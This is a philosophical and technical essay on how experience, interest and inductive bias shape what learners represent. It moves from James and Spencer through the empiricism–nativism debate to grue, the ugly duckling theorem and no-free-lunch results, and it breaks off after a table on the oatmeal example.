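# Experience, interest and inductive bias: what determines what a learner comes to represent

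## James against Spencer: does experience alone shape a mind?

Any system that learns, whether an animal, a person or an artificial neural network, forms representations, which are internal states or codes that stand for features of its input. Two learners in the same world may form similar representations or quite different ones. Which they form depends partly on the statistics of their experience, meaning how often they receive particular inputs and combinations of inputs, and partly on the learners themselves. A learner may have an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes it prefer one hypothesis or representation over another that fits the data equally well. It may also have interests, which make some inputs count for more than others or lead it to seek some out. Philosophers have argued over these contributions at least since John Locke derived all ideas from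 experience and Gottfried Leibniz replied that the mind supplies some of its own.

In the chapter on attention in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James complained that the English empiricists, from Locke to his contemporary Herbert Spencer, had hardly mentioned the subject. He thought this was because they wanted to derive the higher faculties from experience alone and treated experience as something a creature passively receives. Attending, however, is something the creature does. "My experience is what I agree to attend to," James wrote. Millions of things were present to his senses, he said, but never entered his experience because they had no interest for him.

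James used Spencer as his example of the opposite view. In James's telling, Spencer's creature is "absolutely passive clay" on which experience rains down. The clay is marked most deeply where the drops fall thickest, so the frequency of events determines the final shape of the mind. James argued that if experience alone shapes the mind, and the order of events in the world is the same for all, then with enough time every sentient creature should end up with the same mental constitution.

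James answered this view with a thought experiment. Suppose people bred dogs for generations in the Vatican, surrounded by marble sculptures of every form. If frequent experience were enough to teach fine distinctions, the dogs should become connoisseurs of sculpture. James thought that even an eternity among the statues would leave a dog as inartistic as it began, because it had no original interest to which such distinctions could attach. Meanwhile, the dogs would have organized the smells at the bases of the pedestals into an elaborate system that no human custodian could match. He concluded that interest can lay its "weighty index-finger" on particular items and so give the rarest associations more power over thought than the most common ones.

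### What Spencer held

Thirty-five years earlier, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), whose title James reused, Spencer had described mental life as a continuous adjustment of inner relations to outer ones. Suppose things A and B in the environment produce mental states a and b. By Spencer's "law of intelligence", b tends to follow a in proportion to how persistently A and B occur together. If A occurs more persistently with B than with D, then a should call up b rather than d, the state that D produces. Spencer meant this as an ideal that actual creatures only partly meet. A moth, for example, flies into a candle because it doesn't connect the sight of a flame with being burned.

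Spencer saw only two ways the inner links could come to match the outer ones. Either a creator fixed their strengths in advance, or each link grows stronger with the number of times the two states have followed one another. He chose repetition and held that its effects accumulate without limit, so that enough of it makes a link unbreakable.

James's clay is a reasonable picture of Spencer's theory up to this point, but it fits the rest badly. Reflexes and instincts work before the animal has had any relevant experience, and Spencer explained them by the experience of its ancestors. He thought that new habits modify the nervous system, that parents pass on the modification, and that over many generations the tendency becomes built into the animal. His evidence included the young pointer that points at a covey on its first day afield and, far less respectably, supposed differences of character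 between human races. On this account, relations of space and time would leave the deepest inherited trace, because every animal meets them at every waking moment. A newborn's brain would therefore be far from blank. Spencer called it "utterly inadmissible" to hold that a child's intelligence comes wholly from its own experiences, and he attributed most of its growth in childhood to the maturing of the brain. He asked why, if the newborn mind were merely receptive, a cat and a dog from the same household do not reach equal degrees and kinds of intelligence.

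Spencer expected different kinds of creatures to end up with different minds. He held that each kind has a limited and special environment, and that its mental relations come to match whatever recurs most often there. He added that repetition can join the two terms of a relation only if the creature is advanced enough to take in both. He could therefore answer the example of the Vatican dogs by saying that, however much sculpture they see, they cannot learn a distinction whose terms they cannot perceive.

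James knew this, because in the last chapter of the same *Principles* he quoted Spencer on inherited experience for some four pages, including the cat and dog, and called the passage "a brilliant and seductive statement" with a good deal of truth in it. The passive clay is therefore a caricature of Spencer's view, and an odd one, since Spencer's example of household pets supports much the same point as James's dogs. But the thought experiment does apply to Spencer's real position in one respect, because James had his dogs bred in the Vatican *for generations*. If habits of perception pass from parent to offspring and accumulate, the later litters should benefit from the marble sculptures their ancestors saw.

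The charge that Spencer neglected attention is half right. He observed that when a person attends to one thing, images of other objects still fall on the retina but have "extremely little internal effect". He admitted that an astonishing event can bind two ideas tightly even if it happens only once, and attributed such cases to the imperfection of actual minds or to many small tendencies acting together. He even held that no act of cognition is free from feeling, giving the sight of a beautiful statue as an example. But he didn't revise his law to fit these observations. In his account, the strength of a link between ideas still depends on how often they occur together, and feeling accompanies perception without affecting what the creature learns.

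James admired Spencer in his youth but had turned against him by the time he taught Spencer's psychology at Harvard in 1876, as Lempert recounts in *Pragmatic Constructivism* (1997). His first published attack, an essay of 1878, argued that survival is only one of many interests human beings have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*. His publisher, Henry Holt, objected that the essay slighted the environment. James put his complaint more fairly in his private reply, which Lempert quotes. He did not mind Spencer making much of the environment, but objected to his making "nothing of the glaring and patent fact of subjective interests" that work together with it.

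The two men also disagreed about where inborn structure comes from. As Godfrey-Smith notes in *Spencer's version* (1996), Spencer leaned towards what biologists now call Lamarckian mechanisms, in which parents pass on changes they acquired during their lives. James found no good evidence that instincts arose this way. He preferred Darwin's accidental variations, which are present at birth and persist in a line when they help their bearers survive. He distinguished two ways the mind can be shaped. Through the "front door" of the senses, events impress their own order on the mind, so that a dirty sunset comes to suggest a wet morning. Other causes change the brain without teaching us about themselves, as when quinine makes a person's ears ring but the person learns nothing about quinine from the ringing. James thought inborn structure arose in something like this second way.

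Biologists have since sided with James about instinct. Natural selection keeps whatever helped an animal's ancestors to survive and breed, and a rare event, such as an attack by a predator, can matter more to that than a thousand common ones. If ancestral habits were heritable, an animal's brain would instead be a record of what its ancestors met most often. Frequency still matters a great deal within an individual's life, as James conceded. The mind learns that fire burns, that water wets and that fish die on land by copying these truths from outside, very much as Spencer described.

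### Four sources of influence

Nobody has run James's Vatican experiment, and even the result he imagined would not show that interest made the difference. Dogs and custodians also differ in their senses, their brains and where in the room they spend their days. A custodian who found the pedestals fascinating would still not smell what the dog smells, because the dog has a far better nose. Later experiments have had to separate these four influences.

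Spencer's law describes how the statistics of experience influence a learner. To isolate this influence, an experimenter gives identical learners the same inputs at different frequencies and compares what they learn.

Inductive bias leads a learner to prefer one possibility when its experience fits several. A few points on a graph may lie on a straight line, but infinitely many wavy curves also pass through all of them. A learner that chooses the line has a bias towards it, because the curves fit the points equally well. Similarly, a dog might sort statues by size and a person might sort them by period, and both sortings would be equally accurate. Spencer's inherited nervous connections and James's accidental variations would both count as inductive biases whenever they determine such a choice, whatever their origin.

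Interest can act as a weighting on inputs that have already arrived. A simple formula makes the idea exact. Suppose that a learner adjusts itself so as to reduce the total

L = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, p(x) is how often x occurs, e(x) is the size of the learner's error on x, and w(x) is how much an error on x matters. On a pure frequency account, w(x) is 1 for everything. Now let statues make up 990 of every 1,000 things a dog meets and a certain smell the other 10. If the smell has a weight of 200, it contributes 2,000 units of pressure for equal errors, against 990 for all the statues together. This is James's index-finger in arithmetic. For an artificial network, engineers build such weights into the objective, the quantity that training improves. A weighting differs from an inductive bias in where it acts. The bias selects among hypotheses that fit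 equally well, while the weighting changes what counts as a good fit.

Interest can also lead a learner to choose what it experiences, which changes p(x) itself. A dog that walks to the pedestal and puts its nose down receives more smells and fewer sights of statues. James did not separate this choice from weighting when he wrote that his experience was what he agreed to attend to. He came closer to doing so in the last chapter, where he described scientists who conjecture a law and then create experiences in the laboratory to test it. Spencer's special environments also involve some choice, since an animal's range depends partly on where it goes. Doubling an input's weight has the same effect on L as doubling its frequency, so it may be impossible to tell from the finished learner which happened. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of the inputs that reached the learner.

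Whether an influence is inborn is a separate question from whether it is an interest or a bias. James remarked in a footnote to the attention chapter that lasting interests rest on objects that interest us immediately and instinctively, so an interest can be as innate as any bias. A bias can also come from earlier learning, as when a person who grew up with one alphabet reads an unfamiliar mark as one of its letters.

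### Three senses of "represent"

In one sense, the dogs plainly would represent the statues. Light from the marble forms an image on the retina, and an observer with access to the cells there could work out a good deal about the statue's shape. In this sense, a state represents a feature if someone can read the feature out of it. Researchers test neural networks for this by training a small separate program, usually called a probe, to predict the feature from the vector of numbers that the network assigns to an input. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, just as Spencer's unattended retinal images were present and had next to no effect.

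In another sense, to represent a set of inputs is to place them in a pattern of similarities. A connoisseur has similar internal states for two works of the same school, and less similar ones for a Greek original and a Roman copy. A dog might have nearly the same state for all of them. We can compare representations in this sense even between learners whose internal codes have nothing in common, such as a brain and a computer program, because the comparison uses only the relations among inputs within each system. A score of representational similarity measures how closely the pattern of similarities in one system matches the pattern in the other.

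In the remaining sense, a system represents a feature if information about that feature affects what the system goes on to do. The natural test is to change the internal state so that it carries different information about that feature alone, and see whether behaviour changes. James's dogs do not represent the style of a statue in this sense, since nothing they do depends on it.

In practice, a learner can represent a feature in one of these senses and not in another. A probe can recover features that play no part in behaviour. A feature can also govern behaviour while accounting for so little of the variation in the internal states that a similarity score barely reflects it. Two learners with nearly the same pattern of similarities might therefore act differently on the one distinction that matters, so anyone who reports that they "represent the world alike" needs to specify which sense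 is meant.

### Agreement between learners as a test

The consequence James drew from the clay picture can also be used to test it. Researchers use the term convergence when different learners' representations become more similar as their experience, size or ability grows. If the statistics of experience alone fixed a representation, learners with different biases and interests should converge once they had enough experience in common. Lasting differences between their representations would count against the claim. Spencer reasoned this way about the cat and the dog.

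Disagreement between two learners doesn't quite settle the question, however. A defender of experience can always ask for more time, and James's own version of the view allows as much time as it needs. A trend is therefore more informative than a single comparison, because it can show whether the gap between the learners shrinks as their experience grows, and whether it shrinks towards zero or levels off. Learners who share a setting may also have different experiences. The cat spends its day on the wall and the dog by the door, so their minds might differ partly because of what each has chosen to encounter.

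Agreement is even harder to interpret, for a reason James himself gave. In the last chapter, he imagined a hundred beings with memory and the power of comparison. Each receives the same stock of sensations, but in a different order and with different repetitions. Then the sensations stop, and the beings have only their memories. James argued that, given a long time, all hundred would arrange the sensations identically, with grey between white and black and orange between red and yellow. The frequencies differed between beings, so they cannot explain the agreement. It comes from the sensations themselves and a faculty that all the beings share.

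James stipulated this outcome, as he did with the dogs, but the example is enough to show that agreement between people doesn't prove that experience shaped their minds. When people agree that orange lies between red and yellow, the cause might be some regularity in the light that reaches them, the common build of human eyes, or both. The same doubt applies to the Platonic representation hypothesis, a recent proposal that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared representation of reality. Networks that differ in some respects may have the same bias in others, and that bias could explain the convergence.

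How strongly agreement between learners supports the influence of experience therefore depends on what else they have in common. If two breeds of dog, raised apart and then kept in the Vatican, came to sort the pedestals in the same way, this would be weak evidence for the power of experience, since both breeds have a dog's sense of smell and similar reasons for using it. Shared experience would be a much better explanation if a dog and a custodian came to sort the statues in the same way.

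## What empiricists and nativists say about the learner's starting state

Empiricists and nativists have long disagreed about how much two learners have in common before either has had any experience. Empiricists hold that minds start with a few general-purpose learning mechanisms and get their content from experience. Nativists hold that minds also start with many mechanisms or concepts specialized for particular subjects, such as faces or number. Hardly anyone has believed that the newborn mind is a completely blank slate, although popular accounts describe the dispute in those terms. A child learns from its surroundings and a stone does not, so something in the child must explain the difference. The philosophers Laurence and Margolis (2015) remark in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* that if empiricism meant the mind has no innate structure, there would be no empiricists.

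### From white paper to innate similarity

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke asked his readers to suppose that the mind begins as white paper, without any ideas. He held that all its ideas come from the senses or from the mind's observation of its own workings. But he took for granted that people are born able to perceive, remember and make new ideas out of simple ones. Gross and Rey's *Innateness* lists the ways of making new ideas as compounding, comparing and abstracting. A child who has seen milk, snow and chalk can form a general idea of whiteness by leaving out everything but the colour, but seeing them doesn't teach the child how to do this.

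Locke also made an argument that bears on convergence. Nativists of his time appealed to universal consent, arguing that nature must have put the principle "whatever is, is" in us because everyone accepts it. Locke denied that everyone accepts it, since small children have never thought of it. He added that universal agreement would not prove the principle innate if people could have reached it in some other way. Gross and Rey discuss the belief that one has a nose. Practically everyone holds this belief, and would in almost any environment, yet each of us presumably learned it. So agreement among people is no better proof that a belief is innate than that it came from experience.

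Leibniz replied to Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished in about 1704. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to bring the figure out, so the comparison leaves room for learning, but the block is readier to become Hercules than anything else. Leibniz's main argument concerned necessary truths. A person looking at squares scratched in the dirt can see that those squares stand in a certain relation, but the geometer knows that the relation must hold for all such squares, which no number of instances could show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, Leibniz also suggested that part of our endowment might consist of inborn ways of reasoning rather than ideas. On this point he was closer to Locke than their metaphors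 suggest, since Locke also thought the mind had a power, abstraction, before it knew anything.

David Hume reduced the learner's starting equipment further. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he held that all simple ideas first arise as copies of simple impressions. One idea then calls up another because the two resemble each other, because their objects were close in space or time, or because one object caused the other. These principles apply to ideas about any subject. Hume also relied heavily on the imagination, and the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused him of cheating, arguing that someone who explains thought by association isn't entitled to such a faculty. The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends Hume in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He reads the copy principle as a restriction on where ideas come from, which leaves Hume free to suppose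 that we are born with the faculties that work on them. That seems right, and it applies to Locke as well.

Immanuel Kant thought that this equipment could not produce experience of a world of objects. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that the mind arranges what it senses in space and time, and thinks about it using categories such as cause and substance. He argued that we cannot learn these forms by observing objects, because we must already use them to observe any object. In a 1790 reply to a critic, he held that we acquire all our representations, including these forms, and that only the basis for acquiring them is innate. He thought that all humans order experience in space and time, but that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings do.

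The American philosopher W. V. Quine came to the question from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and habit without mentioning inner states. He observed that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), he explained why learning requires at least one of these, an inborn standard of similarity. Suppose we reward an animal for responding to a red circle. It will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, because it treats the ellipse as more like the circle. Without an inborn standard of similarity, it would treat every new stimulus as equally like the old one, and the reward could teach it nothing about how to respond to new stimuli. Hume's principle of resemblance needs such a standard too.

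Quine's learner therefore begins with a pattern of similarities, which is one sense of "representation". Experience can revise the pattern. To an untrained eye, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than a kangaroo, but zoology teaches us to group it with the kangaroo. Quine thought natural selection explained why our inborn standards work as well as they do, since animals whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before they could breed.

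### The modern definition

If everyone accepts innate structure, the disagreement must be about its amount and kind. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism* (2013), define the disagreement in terms of the acquisition base, the set of psychological mechanisms, states and processes that ultimately explain how a person acquires all other psychological traits. The person does not acquire anything in this base by a psychological process. On an empiricist account, the base contains few kinds of mechanism, and each works across many subjects. On a nativist account, it also contains many domain-specific mechanisms, each dealing with a particular subject. Buckner illustrates the contrast with a prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue. A memory that can store any experience would be at the other extreme.

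Both sides can therefore agree that people learn most of what they know. A nativist about faces thinks that a child has to learn each new face, but does so with a system that does not handle chairs. An empiricist thinks that the child learns faces and chairs in the same way, and that the results differ because the inputs do. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (2024), Margolis and Laurence add that a nativist need not believe in innate concepts. By their definition, inborn interests, such as a tendency to attend to certain things or a motivation tied to one domain, count as nativist structure as much as inborn knowledge does, provided they are specialized enough.

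On this definition, empiricist and nativist views fall along a scale. Near the empiricist end, the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that people learn all their concepts and have no innate knowledge of any domain. The psychologist Susan Carey argues for three innate systems, for objects, agents and number, and a few other innate concepts such as cause. Her colleague Elizabeth Spelke argues for six systems. Laurence and Margolis think that innate concepts or learning systems are likely in nearly thirty domains, from geometry and disease to kinship and morality. At the nativist end, Fodor once held that almost every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including CARBURETOR, but he later gave up this view.

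Where a theory falls on the scale depends on how one counts domains. Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that sight, hearing and touch are each innate systems for learning about a particular range of things, and that empiricists therefore already accept several domain-specific learning mechanisms. An empiricist could answer that sight is not specialized for any subject because it provides material for learning about all of them. The definition does not settle which of them is right.

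The amount of structure a learner starts with also doesn't determine how much of it lasts. Carruthers warns against treating "innate" as a synonym for "unalterable". People are born disliking bitter tastes, but many come to enjoy them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that children begin with innate theories of the world and replace them as evidence comes in, much as scientists do. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain describes this view as empiricism with a concession to nativism. If Gopnik is right, two learners could begin with different theories and still come to agree. Carey, by contrast, thinks the innate systems keep operating alongside whatever the child learns later.

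### The case for specialized systems

The best-known argument for nativism is the poverty of the stimulus. If a general-purpose learner could not acquire some trait from the information available to it, then actual learners who do acquire the trait must have something more specialized. Noam Chomsky made the argument famous by applying it to grammar, but Margolis and Laurence also give an example involving squirrels. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without any solid objects to handle. When he later gave them nuts, they tried to bury them in the hard floor of a room, scratching as if to dig a hole and then going through the motions of covering the nuts with earth and patting it down.

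Critics object that all learning goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Fiona Cowie pointed out that someone who has eaten a few curries can recognize a new one, and that it would be absurd to credit them with an innate system for curry. Margolis and Laurence reply that the argument was always a comparison: it requires that a general-purpose learner with the same evidence would reach a different result, or none, and induction about curry does not meet that condition. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument more vulnerable as general-purpose learning improves. If such a learner acquires a trait from the evidence a child gets, the argument fails for that trait. Prinz and others have long maintained that nativists underestimate what statistical methods can do.

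Nativists also argue from the many specialized learning systems of other animals. A desert ant wanders in search of food, then walks straight home across ground with almost no landmarks by keeping track of its turns and the distance it has covered. When researchers lengthened ants' legs with stilts, the ants overshot the nest, and ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. People are animals too, so nativists expect us to have inherited some systems of this kind and to have evolved others of our own.

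Empiricists reply that we can't infer much about humans from ants. Buckner accepts that insects in predictable environments may rely on a few rigid innate mechanisms, but denies that this is evidence against empiricism about flexible generalists such as primates and crows. Cain notes that humans live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, and that our unusually long childhood looks like an adaptation for learning. Both points count against the view that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, but less against the view of Carey and Spelke, who posit a few such systems and a great deal of later learning.

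Experiments on ferrets are harder for nativists to explain. Neuroscientists operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. When the ferrets grew up, cells there responded to the orientation of lines, as cells in visual cortex do, and the animals could approach objects they could only have detected by sight. Critics of nativism conclude that the input to a region of cortex largely determines what it comes to represent. Laurence and Margolis argue that the evidence on how brains reorganize favours nativism when examined in detail. The ferret experiments by themselves support neither side's general theory. They show that one area of cortex can take over another's function, but the signals still came from an eye that developed without learning, and detecting the orientation of a line is very different from having a concept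 of number or of another mind.

Locke's favourite argument for empiricism was its simplicity. Both sides accept that people learn from experience, so a theory that needs nothing else is simpler than one that adds innate ideas. Prinz still argues this way. But Cain observes that a mind without specialized parts would be an oddity in a body full of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) similarly argues that simplicity should include fit with evolutionary biology. Once biology is considered, simplicity gives empiricism no initial advantage. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), Laurence and Margolis argue for nativism without claiming to prove it. Their seven arguments together form one inference to the best explanation.

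### General-purpose modules and artificial learners

Artificial neural networks have given the old question a practical form, because engineers must decide what to put into a system before training begins. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for algorithms, r for the formats in which the mind represents things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. He takes empiricists, Locke included, to set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. Buckner objects that this describes the most radical behaviourists and misses Locke and Hume, as well as most of the people who build neural networks.

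Buckner keeps k at zero but allows a lot of general machinery. He proposes that a rational mind needs several innate modules, including perception, memory, imagination, attention and reflection, which operate in different ways but contain no innate ideas. He holds that simple concepts first arise through systematic transformations of sensory input, rather than through copying as Hume thought, and that these transformations are not initially specific to any subject. A system for recognizing faces could then develop as general operations become specialized through learning. He calls the view the "new empiricist DoGMA", from "domain-general modular architecture", and means the name partly as a warning to himself.

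A public debate in 2017 between Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks, shows how narrow the remaining gap can be. LeCun's networks have a built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves to another part of the image. Marcus called this innate knowledge, and could quote a 1989 paper by LeCun and colleagues that described it as a priori knowledge of the task. Buckner replies that the assumption also helps with non-spatial data, so it is a general bias that an empiricist can accept. Buckner's argument is stronger under the modern definition.

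Buckner hopes to test the philosophical dispute experimentally by building some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities, then comparing which perform better or more like people. If a general system succeeded, it would show that such a system can acquire the knowledge in question from the kind of data it was trained on. Buckner recognizes that this would show how people acquire the knowledge only if the system and the brain also share the relevant mechanisms.

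The philosopher Robert Long applies the dispute to artificial systems. He calls a system nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features, and empiricist if all its initial features are general. He distinguishes the claim that nativism is the only possible way to build human-level AI from the claim that it is the most practical way. He finds the arguments that it is the only way unconvincing, because they borrow from poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments about children, and a machine can have far more data than a child. He also argues that evolution produced human minds without anyone first supplying the right knowledge.

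Long sees a practical trade-off between writing useful structure into a system by hand and letting the system evolve or learn it. He thinks the past decade has favoured learning, and cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that methods exploiting more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive search. Buckner places the same program in the tradition of hand-coded knowledge, and it did contain plenty of that, so it can be hard to say which approach a success supports. Long's argument about data also limits what such successes can show about people, since a machine that learns grammar from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes does not show that a child could learn it from a few years of conversation.

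### What the positions imply about convergence

These philosophers' views have consequences for how similar different learners' representations should become, though they were mostly not writing about that question. The table shows what to expect on each view if learners have plenty of experience.

| Starting state | Members of one species | Different species | Humans and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
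| A few general mechanisms | Agreement wherever their experience is alike | Agreement as far as their senses and surroundings provide similar input | Agreement, given similar input and enough of it |
| General-purpose modules without innate content | Agreement, from similar modules as well as similar experience | Agreement where both the modules and the input are similar | More agreement as machines gain counterparts of attention, memory and the rest |
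| Many specialized systems | Agreement in the specialized domains even when experience differs | Agreement in domains where both species have such a system, and differences elsewhere | Little agreement in those domains, unless engineers build in similar systems or the data make up for them |
| Kant's forms of experience | Agreement on the broad structure of space, time and cause | Beyond our power to judge | Beyond our power to judge |

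The column for a single species is the least useful for separating the views, because members of a species share innate structure as well as experience. Carruthers treats universality as evidence of innateness, but he requires the trait to emerge reliably across a wide range of conditions, and he combines this with early appearance and a plausible evolutionary purpose. The strength of the evidence depends on the variation in conditions, because agreement among children from similar homes is compatible with every row of the table.

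Comparing species is of limited help in deciding between empiricism and nativism, because species share ancestors. Spelke thinks that many animals begin with much the same core systems as human infants, so a nativist can attribute similarities between a child's and a monkey's representations to common descent. Machines don't share this ancestry, so if a network that began with only general mechanisms came to represent objects or numbers as people do, it could not have inherited the resemblance.

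However, a network's resemblance to us could come from the data we produce. People write the text and take the photographs from which many networks learn, and they describe the world using the concepts they already have. Suppose children have innate help in dividing the world into agents and objects. Their language will reflect the division, and a network trained on that language may learn it without any innate help. A nativist about human beings can therefore accept that people and machines represent the world in similar ways, and attribute part of the similarity to the innate structure of the people who produced the data.

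## Why data alone cannot fix a representation

Empiricists and nativists agree that a learner must start with something. One reason is that lives are short and surroundings are confusing. Another is that even a complete and accurate record of everything a learner has met can fit many representations equally well. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several versions of this second argument, which differ in how much they prove.

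### Green and grue

The emeralds people have examined so far were green, so we expect the next one to be green too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the same emeralds also support a different expectation. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2036, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If a long run of things with the same property always supports the conclusion that the next one will have it, whatever the property is, then our emeralds support the prediction that those first examined in 2036 will be blue.

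Whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" in the same way with the colours exchanged. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as grue if examined before 2036 and bleen otherwise, and would think green the contrived word. Simple arithmetic shows that the symmetry is exact. If green is 0 and blue is 1, and a stone examined before the date is 0 and any other is 1, then adding the two digits, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 0 for grue things and 1 for bleen things. Adding the time digit again gives back the colour. A learner that stores colour and time therefore has the same information as one that stores grueness and time, and each code is equally easy to compute from the other.

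Philosophers have proposed several reasons to prefer "green" to "grue". Richard Swinburne pointed out that we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue. This depends on our eyes. An animal whose eyes contained a clock, and swapped their signals for green and blue in 2036, would see grue directly. Goodman thought we should rely on predicates that have served in successful predictions before, and "green" has a much longer record than "grue". Quine's inborn standards of similarity would favour green from birth. Each of these answers relies on something the learner already has, whether senses, habits or inborn standards. Natural selection does not fully explain the inborn standards, because an ancestor who expected blue emeralds in 2036 would have survived just as well as ours did. Selection could have favoured green only for some further reason, such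 as the resources needed to grow the clock.

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the puzzle is less general than it looks. Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, and other facts ordinarily break it. For example, we know something about the chemistry that makes a stone green, and it doesn't depend on when a jeweller first looks at the stone. A defender of grue could restore the symmetry by rewriting chemistry, and eventually all of science, in grue-like terms. But Norton argues that we would then have strong reasons to think the two sciences describe the same facts in different notation, as two physicists do when they describe one light signal from different frames of reference. Nobody could express any difference that remained, so we should not expect a theory of induction to detect it.

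Norton's argument suggests that two learners differ only in notation if one's code relabels the other's throughout, and they expect to see the same things and act the same way. Learners that expect stones of different colours in 2036 really do differ. However, Norton's argument does not solve the older problem that any pattern can continue in many ways. A learner that uses chemistry to choose between green and grue has to assume that what it learned from other stones also holds for emeralds, which is another generalization from past cases.

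### The ugly duckling

Quine's answer to Goodman relies on the idea that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every property is allowed, a learner cannot discover such similarities by counting the properties that things share. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does.

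Suppose that the world contains four birds: two swans A and B, a duckling C and a goose D. Treat every possible class of birds as a property, however odd. Each bird is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes, counting the empty one. The two swans belong together to four of them:

{A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D}.

The first swan and the duckling also belong together to four:

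{A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D}.

Every other pair of birds also shares four classes. With n objects, a class that contains two given objects can include or leave out each of the remaining n − 2, so any two objects share 2^(n−2) classes. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because for any two of the four birds, exactly eight classes contain one but not the other.

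In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls the conclusion absurd and considers which assumptions one might drop to avoid it. One could question what the proof assumes about infinity, or hold that only a few predicates stand for genuine properties. Allowing infinitely many properties doesn't obviously help. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin noted in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end.

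Restricting the list of properties, or giving some of them more weight, does make the swans more alike than other pairs. If the class {A, B} has a weight of 10 and every other class a weight of 1, the classes shared by the two swans have a total weight of 13, while those shared by any other pair have a total of 4. But the learner has to get these weights from somewhere, and different weights can make different things similar. With enough weight on stripes, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

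Spencer would have looked to frequency for the weights, but frequency alone does not supply suitable ones. Suppose we weight each class by the probability p that the next bird the learner meets belongs to it. For our four birds, the classes that A and B share then have a total weight of

2 × (1 + p(A) + p(B)).

The total depends only on how common the two birds are. If the learner meets the duckling seven times in ten and each of the other birds once in ten, the first swan shares 3.6 units with the duckling and 2.4 with the other swan.

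Real learners do better because they perceive birds through eyes or cameras, rather than as bare tokens. Eyes and cameras register some features and miss others, and learners can then learn a great deal from the statistics of the registered features. A learner that registers colour and length can find out that white feathers and long necks tend to go together. In terms of the theorem, its senses have already set the weight of most of the sixteen classes to zero.

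*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) offers a more general weighting, based on the length of the program that generates each class. Classes with shorter programs get more weight, so simple classes count for more than gerrymandered ones. This restores differences in similarity without a list of approved features, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", the program for grue would be shorter than the program for green.

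The two puzzles are closely related, and *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) gives a general theorem that covers both. If we replace the four birds with four stones, one green and one blue examined before 2036 and one green and one blue examined afterwards, then "green" and "grue" are two of the sixteen classes. Each has two members, and the count does not make one more natural than the other.

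### No free lunch

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program which accepts every generalization consistent with its examples can't go beyond them. To go further, it needs a bias, which he defined as any basis, other than "strict consistency with the instances", for choosing one generalization over another (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 survey of bias in machine learning).

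Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the difficulty with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and either reeks or does not, so there are eight kinds. Assume that the kind determines whether a bowl is tasty. A learner has tried six kinds and liked none, leaving only the two that are both hot and bright. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not, and the six observations rule out all but four: both remaining kinds are tasty, neither is, only the one that reeks is, or only the other is.

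For each untried kind, two of the four labellings make it tasty and two do not. So even after six bad breakfasts, a learner with no preference among the labellings has no more reason to expect an untried kind to be tasty than not.

No preference helps the learner on average. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved this in the 1990s, in results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The table gives the share of wrong predictions about the two untried kinds for a learner that expects both to be bad and one that expects both to be tasty.

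| What is true of the untried kinds | Learner expects neither to be tasty | Learner expects both to be tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only the one that reeks is tasty | ½ | ½ |
| Only the other is tasty | ½ | ½ |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

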